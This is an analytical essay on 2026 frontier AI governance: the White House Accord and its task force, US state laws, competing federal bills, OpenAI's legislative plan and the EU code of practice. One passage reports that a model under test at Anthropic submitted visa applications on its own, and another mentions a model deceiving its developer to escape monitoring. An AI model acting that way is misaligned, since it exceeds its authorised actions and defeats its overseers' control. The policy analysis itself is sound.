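Six executives signed beside President Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, as Altman was giving the keynote at its developer conference. The December list named SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI had become part of SpaceX, so no member had left.

Nvidia is an odd signatory because the Accord's four layers concern companies that train and deploy frontier models, which is a minor part of Nvidia's business. Nvidia influences safety mainly by supplying chips to the other five signatories and most of their rivals, and the Accord does not cover whom it sells to.

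Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord. Both sell access to signatories' models through their cloud services, so some of their customers will get whatever benefit it brings, but it doesn't cover models that the two companies build themselves. Microsoft evidently doesn't object to all scrutiny, since it signed an access agreement with CAISI in May. No Chinese or European developer signed the Accord either, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral can continue as before.

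### Supporters and critics

The signatories disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Amodei called it "a start" and told reporters that how to address the technology's "very real risks" was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also said that it was a start and would not be the only thing they ever did. Sacks, in Basu's account, saw it as closer to the finish. He declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. The disagreement matters for policy because Congress should prepare to follow the Accord with something stronger if it is a start, but a government that thinks the job is done will not add to it.

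The main argument for the Accord is flexibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks it balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, and he points out that they also innovate in safety. A company that discovers a better way to monitor its models can adopt it without waiting for an agency to rewrite a rule.

President Trump gave another reason for self-policing, saying that the models' complexity made it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The models are complex, but his Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute already test them.

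Robin Jia, a computer scientist at USC, doubts that the companies' intentions match the public's interest closely enough to justify trusting them so much, and expects hacking incidents to have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that he believes drives unsafe decisions. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, and this criticism fits the pact's text best.

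Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to. As in 2023, nobody appears to have recorded each company's practices when it signed. If all six have auditors next year, it will again be hard to tell how many would have hired them without signing.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, President Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, which also has three vice chairs.

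Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, the agency with the best claim to enforce a company's public promises. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, previously led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. Scott Kupor used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders are large donors to Leading the Future. These backgrounds don't prove what any of them will do, but a developer will surely notice that the people who hear its safety reports include one who helped run the campaign against Anthropic.

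A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force had not yet formally adopted its charter, but its leaders responded by warning every AI company that late notification, poor corrective action and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI task force starts work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, beginning a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers are to report on three topics: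 cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

A reporting system could matter more than the Accord itself. Much of what the public knows about the year's incidents comes from the companies, which chose when to disclose them and how to describe them. If officials heard about each break-in the same day, they could warn the victims, and after twenty reports they could see a pattern that no single company would.

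### The December dates

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force's leaders met the six companies and agreed one. The White House published it in a post on X. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out the dates:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
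| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

Dates make a promise easier to check. In November, nobody could have accused a company of breaking the Accord, because the company could always say it still planned to comply. From 1 January, a company without an auditor can be accused of breaking it.

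The order of the steps is odd, though, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards they will presumably audit against. They may help write those standards, which would be useful but would leave them later judging their own work. They have no deadline for finishing, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the Accord nonbinding.

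The board meeting is only an aim, so a company can miss it without breaking its word. The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce, so it could meet the rest without telling anyone outside the government who its auditor is or what its standards require. Setting up the internal team may also be very easy, since a company that already has a safety team could rename it.

Twenty-eight days is little time to choose an auditor for a frontier model. Few organisations can do the work, and six of the largest customers in the industry now want an auditor at once. A company that has worked with outside testers for years can probably sign a contract in time, but one that hasn't may hire whoever is free. A hurried choice could be hard to undo once the auditor has learned the company's systems.

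### Power and the will to use it

In June, the US government took two of the world's most advanced models off the market with one directive. In September, it asked six companies to sign a one-page document that described what they "should" do. Bargaining strength alone does not easily explain the September result.

The simplest explanation is that the White House didn't want more. Suppose a government could make refusal so damaging to developers that they would accept 100 units of safety, but its officials see no benefit beyond the first 10. The officials will ask for 10, and improving their outside option further won't change that, because they already have enough leverage. The president's public statements fit this explanation, as do the vice president's stated preference for working with companies over regulating them, which Robles reported, and the absence of new rules from the task force's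 first agenda.

The government's power may also be less useful than it looks. Officials can use an export directive to stop people from using a model, but not to hire an auditor or put an independent director on a board. They could offer to leave a company's models alone if it accepts an audit, but the threat behind the offer has to be believable. That threat can be much stronger against one developer than against all of them together. When Anthropic's models became unavailable, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If officials withdrew all the signatories' leading models at once, they would hurt thousands of American businesses and a stock market that the president likes to cite.

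The threat may also have worked without anyone mentioning it. OpenAI's compliance over GPT-5.6 shows that a request from this government can change a release. Executives who remembered June may have signed in September partly to stay on good terms with the government, and may hire auditors in December for the same reason. If they did sign for that reason, the Accord is less voluntary than it looks, and perhaps more likely to last. But companies that sign out of fear will do whatever keeps officials happy, which may not make their models safe.

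These explanations can all be partly true. Events in January should help to distinguish between them. A missed deadline with no consequences would support the first explanation, while a company hiring an auditor after only a private phone call would support the third.

The developers' position also differed from the pollution models, in which the company resists the regulator's demands. In September 2026 at least one of the signatories wanted a slower pace of development than the government was prepared to discuss. Amodei may have asked for it knowing that the answer would be no, since a company risks little by supporting a slowdown that won't happen. Officials could have tested whether he meant it by offering a slowdown, with terms that applied to every American developer and inspectors to check compliance. They never made the offer, so nobody knows how many of the six would have accepted.

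Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a plan the companies accept is probably too weak, and the Accord fits that warning fairly well. But the companies did not have to bargain the White House down to it, because the president had already ruled out restrictions. A tougher negotiating stance would have made no difference unless the government had wanted a tougher result.

### Strong powers without a procedure

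People who want safer AI have good reasons to be cautious about officials simply using the powers they showed in June. How well an informal power is used depends on the judgement of whoever holds it, and in 2026 the government used its strongest measures twice against the same company. Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of the president's political movement. Even if every official acted for sound reasons of national security, a rival company or a foreign government could easily suspect otherwise.

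Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's label in court and won at least a temporary order. Export controls are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual public notice requirements and the usual form of judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but those take time, and a nineteen-day restriction may end before a judge considers them.

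Uncertainty also affects what developers tell the government. CAISI can test models with reduced safeguards because companies choose to provide them. A company would have a reason to share less if it came to believe that an alarming result might get its product taken off the market, with no published standard and no appeal. It may also prefer not to report incidents if it can't tell whether "will not be tolerated" means a reprimand by phone or another directive.

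Aviation has a tested remedy for this. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a NASA program, and in return the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for unintentional violations. The protection doesn't cover accidents or deliberate violations. Michael's reporting system could make developers a similar offer, with heavier consequences for a company that hides an incident than for one that reports it within days.

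There is a case for keeping some emergency power. If a model could help attackers break into hospitals or power stations, a six-month hearing would be useless, and no statute is ready that would allow faster action. The June restrictions were at least short. But officials can act quickly without keeping the rules secret. They could suspend a model at once and still give the developer written reasons within a few days, a quick review by someone outside the department, and an end date for the suspension unless they renew it. They could also publish in advance what kinds of test result would trigger a suspension, and apply the same test to every developer.

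Those protections would also strengthen the government's bargaining position. Developers can discount a threat that depends on an official's mood, or try to remove it by befriending the official. Both would be harder with a published rule that officials had already applied to a company they liked.

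## How developers shaped state and federal bills in the United States

Officials could use their own authority to publish rules for suspending a model, but a later administration could drop them just as easily. A statute would last longer, and several bills in Congress in 2026 would have created one. State legislatures acted before Congress, passing laws that mostly govern what developers disclose. Developers lobbied over nearly all of these state and federal bills, and comparing early versions with later ones shows which duties remained.

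### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024. His early version would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their safety measures to it under penalty of perjury. It would also have let the attorney general sue a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

In a letter that July, Anthropic asked the state to drop the new agency and to rely mainly on punishing developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing particular precautions beforehand. Start-up founders had attacked the perjury clause, and people who build on openly published models feared that they would count as developers themselves. Wiener responded in August by removing the agency and the perjury clause, narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, and exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on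 further training of someone else's model.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models were just as dangerous.

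Wiener's concessions moved one developer from criticism to lukewarm support, but the bill still failed. The original version might have failed sooner. Even so, before legislators weaken a bill to win over one company, they should find out whether its support will change the result.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. Wiener built S.B. 53 largely on those ideas. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to tell the state about serious incidents and about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also bars them from making materially false statements about such risks.

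S.B. 53 drops the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also drops the requirements that developers hire an auditor each year and be able to shut a model down.

Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 shortly before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The signed law has a much narrower provision that lets the state accept incident reports made under federal rules it considers equivalent. Nobody has shown who got the audit duty removed. The academics' report was not the reason, since it favoured outside evaluation.

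### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Industry groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would later pass amendments they had agreed with her. The amended act closely follows S.B. 53, removes the release ban and lowers the maximum penalties by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

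| | S.B. 1047, as vetoed | S.B. 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
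| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The bargaining in New York also added provisions that give the state's Department of Financial Services some power to make rules under the act and require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

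Illinois legislators passed S.B. 315 in 2026. It requires safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports within 72 hours, and it protects whistleblowers. Unlike the laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the audit requirement is well written but doubts that Illinois can make it work. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the law gives no agency explicit power to write them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being undemanding.

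The duties that survived in these states require a developer to disclose information, while most of those that failed would have restricted what it could release. One likely reason is industry pressure, and another is that nobody could say with much confidence how to measure an "unreasonable risk". Both reasons favour disclosure duties, so the final texts can't show how much each contributed.

### What the state laws can enforce

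S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that publishes no framework, breaks the one it published, misstates a catastrophic risk or fails to report an incident. The law gives legal force to policies that companies had been free to ignore, but each company still writes its own. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's rivals provide.

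A company's duty to follow its own framework can be hard to enforce when the framework is vague. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's reading of its own framework was wrong.

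Bullock reviewed the law just over five months after it took effect and mentions no penalty under it, which is weak evidence that there had been none. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

The penalties are also small relative to developers' revenue. S.B. 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer may care more about the embarrassment, or about plaintiffs using a finding that it broke the law in lawsuits against it.

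### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before anyone formally introduces a bill. The draft gave Obernolte some of the federal override of state AI laws he had long wanted, and gave Trahan some of the added oversight of AI she wanted.

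The draft's safety duties largely copy those in the state laws. A large developer would have to publish a framework, review it every year, and report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft counts some events as incidents even if they cause no harm but, unlike the state laws, does not count a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

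The larger change is a licensing system for auditors. Within a year of the act passing, and every six months after that, a large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The auditor would see unredacted documents, check whether the developer was complying, and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The Accord's auditors only check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. CAISI would become a separate agency with $100 million a year, and could set rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoke their licences. The arrangement is close to the commission that Dean Ball proposed, but it omits the protection from lawsuits that he included.

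Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a developer that went 30 days without a required auditor could owe $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may be weaker than S.B. 53, even though it looks much harsher, because the state laws don't clearly cap a continuing violation at one penalty a day. A state might therefore be able to charge several penalties at once.

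Under the draft, CAISI could fine a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records. But Bullock found that the draft didn't clearly require the developer to do anything if the auditor reported that the developer's precautions were useless.

In return for these duties, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The phrase is new to federal pre-emption law, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. The draft would almost certainly block enforcement of S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315. States could probably still enforce a law on how companies offer chatbots to children, unless it required changes to how the model was trained. Bullock concluded that the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the pre-emption clause.

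The clause had opponents in both parties. Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican from Texas, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

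### Seven weeks of revision

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The June draft was public, so anyone can compare it with the bill and see what changed.

The new pre-emption clause was narrower, but it omitted the three-year limit. It covered state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and expressly exempted laws protecting children and rules for people who use AI.

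Fewer companies would face the fullest scrutiny. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a large developer would need only a yearly check of its compliance with the act. Only developers that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would have their safety precautions assessed continuously.

The bill also partly filled the gap Bullock had found. An auditor who thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The developer would get written reasons and a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

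A developer might well prefer this to what happened to Anthropic in June. The bill would make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as espionage, so the protection would depend partly on how courts read the clause.

Capitol Releases carries an endorsement from Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Purser had worried about the June draft but credited the sponsors with listening to feedback. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argues that the state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to build. It also objects that the bill gave whistleblowers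 no way to report violations.

ARI also objects that the bill leaves the first decision to release a risky model to its developer, which keeps much of the revenue while the public bears most of the risk. The developer would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and if they do, the bill treats the precautions as adequate. An emergency order could correct a bad decision, but only after an auditor or official had noticed it.

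### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill with Republicans Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and John Thune, the majority leader. In early September, the unfinished bill seemed to be the only one with a chance of passing in 2026, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A researcher resigning from Anthropic had just warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

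AI developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft Senate AI bill that the senators had not published, so everyone else had to rely on leaks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, that the senators were debating a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

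On paper, this exchange was bigger than the one in the House, because the federal government would gain power over releases and the states would lose more. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes disputes over how far the bill should go. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026) on 16 September, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for standards that the government would set and enforce. The coalition wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed.

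By 29 September, the day of the Accord, the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, he objected when the Democrat Mark Warner tried to pass a bill without a formal vote, which a single objection is enough to stop. Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release.

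Warner's 45-day period would have been longer than the longest period in President Trump's voluntary framework, which was 30 days. Anyone deciding that day whether to sign the Accord could see a compulsory version failing nearby.

### The bills after the election

The strongest proposals came after the November election. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills, not including the Senate draft that had been the favourite in September. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

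| Proposal | Who checks developers | Can the government stop a model? | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors | Only by asking a court | Loses laws on model development for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private auditors | Yes, for a limited time | Loses duties on the same subjects, with no end date | Since revised |
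| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft | Commerce secretary, who can demand proof of care | Yes | Overrides state AI laws | No agreed bill announced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private auditors | Yes | Stronger laws survive | Awaiting action |
| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | Yes, as release needs approval | Stronger laws survive | Awaiting action |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |

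The duties that state legislators gave up in 2024 and 2025 were under consideration again, and the leading bills no longer included pre-emption. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require human oversight of automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

None of the three bills had passed either chamber. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

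### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law on 2 June, the same day as President Trump's order on voluntary testing. The plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports, protection for model weights and whistleblowers, and penalties for companies that don't comply. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. Congress would then cancel state laws on the same risks. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation and urged "meaningful action over policy perfection" (quoted by Gold).

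OpenAI may sincerely want Congress to bind it, because a company that fears careless rivals has reason to want one law for all of them. Its plan goes further than the state laws by making federal testing compulsory, and it rejects blanket protection from liability. According to CSIS, OpenAI made a similar request in 2023, when it openly called for licensing of powerful models.

But a licensing agency can refuse a licence, whereas under the 2026 plan CAISI could recommend precautions but not block a release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for finishing its tests, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could weaken the tests just by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI had also opposed the one state bill that came close to limiting releases in California, though it gave the lack of a federal approach as a reason.

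The less generous reading is that OpenAI was offering to accept light federal duties in exchange for an end to state law. Much of the plan would write OpenAI's existing practices into law, including the tests it had already agreed to with CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that the plan's most important duties depend on methods that nobody has yet developed, such as ways to evaluate severe risks. Under the plan, pre-emption would start once the federal framework is "in place", which could mean when the auditors and tests are working or when the president signs the bill. If it means the signing, states might lose years of enforcement before the auditors and tests are working.

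A federal law that pre-empts state laws can leave the public less safe than waiting would, even if it is stronger than the state laws it replaces. Suppose, with invented figures, that existing state laws provide 10 units of safety and there is a 40% chance that a large state will soon pass a law that provides 50. Without a federal law, the public can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 units. A federal law that provides 20 units and cancels all state laws would double current safety but leave the public 6 units worse off than waiting. If the same law set a minimum that states could exceed, the public could expect 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32 units. If the chance of a strong state law is only 10%, waiting provides an expected 14 units, and the deal with pre-emption is better than waiting.

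Companies have a legitimate argument for pre-emption, since it would spare them dozens of slightly different duties, and states lack the federal government's access to classified information. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, makes the same case for a uniform standard. The argument is stronger for forms and deadlines than for substantive requirements. The three state laws are already very similar, so pre-emption would mainly take away a state's chance to go further later.

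OpenAI's published positions fit both readings. It appears willing to accept legal requirements for testing and disclosure, but not to let officials make the final decision on a release. Its attitude to the December bills will be a better test, because they would bind it without offering pre-emption in return. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called that week for standards to keep people in control of AI, according to Hashim and colleagues, but calling for standards commits them to much less than backing a particular bill would. Anthropic has already supported one binding law without pre-emption, S.B. 53, although it was following most of that law's requirements anyway.

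### Would Congress really act?

Congress's record would have given a developer little reason to fear a safety law before late 2026. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's selective list of federal AI bills, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), had one entry under enacted legislation. This was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. Congress did have demanding bills before it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.

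In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Companies therefore still faced a real prospect of state legislation, though the likely result was a disclosure law with modest fines. In the bargaining models, that threat is enough to get companies to offer frameworks and reports voluntarily, but it gives them little reason to offer control over releases.

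The public favoured regulating AI far more than Congress did. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But someone who wants warning labels and someone who wants to ban superintelligence would both favour "guardrails", and the poll doesn't show whether the issue would change anyone's vote. It makes some kind of law more plausible but leaves open how strict it would be.

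The threat grew after the election. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, is already a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. But President Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 senators if all of them vote. The bills would also give their main powers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whom Bullock described in the summer as generally sceptical of AI safety concerns.

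The threat is weaker still because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost at once. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, developers would have until December 2028, a month before the next president takes office, to comply with most of it.

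## The European Union's binding duties and negotiated code

Most frontier developers already have binding safety duties, whatever Congress does, because they sell their models in the European Union. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Legislators kept those duties short and general, and left the details to a code of practice that outside experts would write with the companies' help. The EU therefore legislated first and negotiated afterwards, whereas Wildeford expects customs to develop first and then become law.

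### What the Act requires

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer has further duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that the model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. The developer must test the model (partly by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how good the security must be.

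The code fills in those details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last concerns only the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, what it does instead and why that satisfies the law, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the AI Office mainly checks whether they follow the code, and it promised to be patient with those that couldn't do everything at once. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

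In the bargaining models, a company that refuses a deal only risks a future law. In the EU, the law applies whether or not the company signs the code, so refusing mainly means extra work to prove that it complies. As an invented example, suppose a developer could meet the Act's duties in its own way for 80 and would spend another 30 on proving it. It will sign any code that costs less than 110. The code can therefore require only somewhat more than the developer thinks the law does. If the developer expects the AI Office hardly ever to check, it can spend less on meeting the duties and on proving that it has, so it will accept only a weaker code.

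### How the drafts changed

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from AI developers, other businesses, universities and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and collected comments on each. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts at each stage, as the European Commission had announced at the outset. The Commission had planned to finish in May, but the final version came out on 10 July 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

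Anyone can compare the published drafts with the final text. Several safety measures changed:

| Measure | Earlier draft | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | November 2024: indicators for judging whether a company has carried out a measure | None |
| Large-scale discrimination | November 2024: on the list of systemic risks | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess |
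| Outside assessment before release | March 2025: a separate commitment to an outside assessment of systemic risk, including tests of the model | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Security of model weights | March 2025: at least a level defined by RAND | A goal that the company defines, covering at least insiders and outside thieves who don't work for a state |

The experts had already dropped the indicators by March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they made the reporting duties more precise instead, and says readers should not expect the indicators to return. Without them, compliance with the code is harder to check, a problem the White House promises also had.

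The four remaining risks are loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it makes the first judgement about which ones matter.

The change to outside assessment may be the most important. An outside tester can report what a model can do, but a full risk assessment also covers whether the company's precautions are good enough to justify releasing it. The final text leaves that judgment to the company and the AI Office. A company can also skip the outside tests if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

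All these changes made the code easier for companies, although fixed indicators might have gone out of date within a year. The final chapter is still more demanding than S.B. 53 or the amended RAISE Act. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, and it has as little as two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It also promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. As with the Seoul commitments, the company writes the criteria for that decision, but under the code a regulator can tell it they are inadequate.

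### Complaints about access

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting of the code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarises their evidence. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, attended the developers' workshops. In other workshops, publishers, small businesses and civil society groups were mostly limited to voting for questions with emoji on an online platform. The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies helping the Commission with the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

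Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied favouritism and said that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of workshops for developers. A better defence would be that the workshops were no secret and had a purpose, since the companies that train these models know best which tests are practical. The experts also held separate discussions with member states and planned to invite civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

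The last few months of drafting are harder to defend. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, write that the Commission met privately with a few leading American companies and showed the latest text only to them. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a think tank that wants strict enforcement. If they are right, other participants couldn't respond to the companies' comments on that text, because the experts published no draft between March and July.

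Nemitz and Oueslati also think that some officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it. A company could then get concessions by threatening not to sign. Officials who need signatures for a voluntary promise are vulnerable to the same threat, but the Commission had less reason to be, because the Act lets it make a code generally valid throughout the EU without any company's signature.

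It is much harder to show that lobbying caused particular changes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The third draft was lighter, but the experts also had comments from hundreds of other participants, some of whom wanted a shorter text too. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, and so knew what legislators had meant it to do, complained in March 2025 that the drafts were watering it down.

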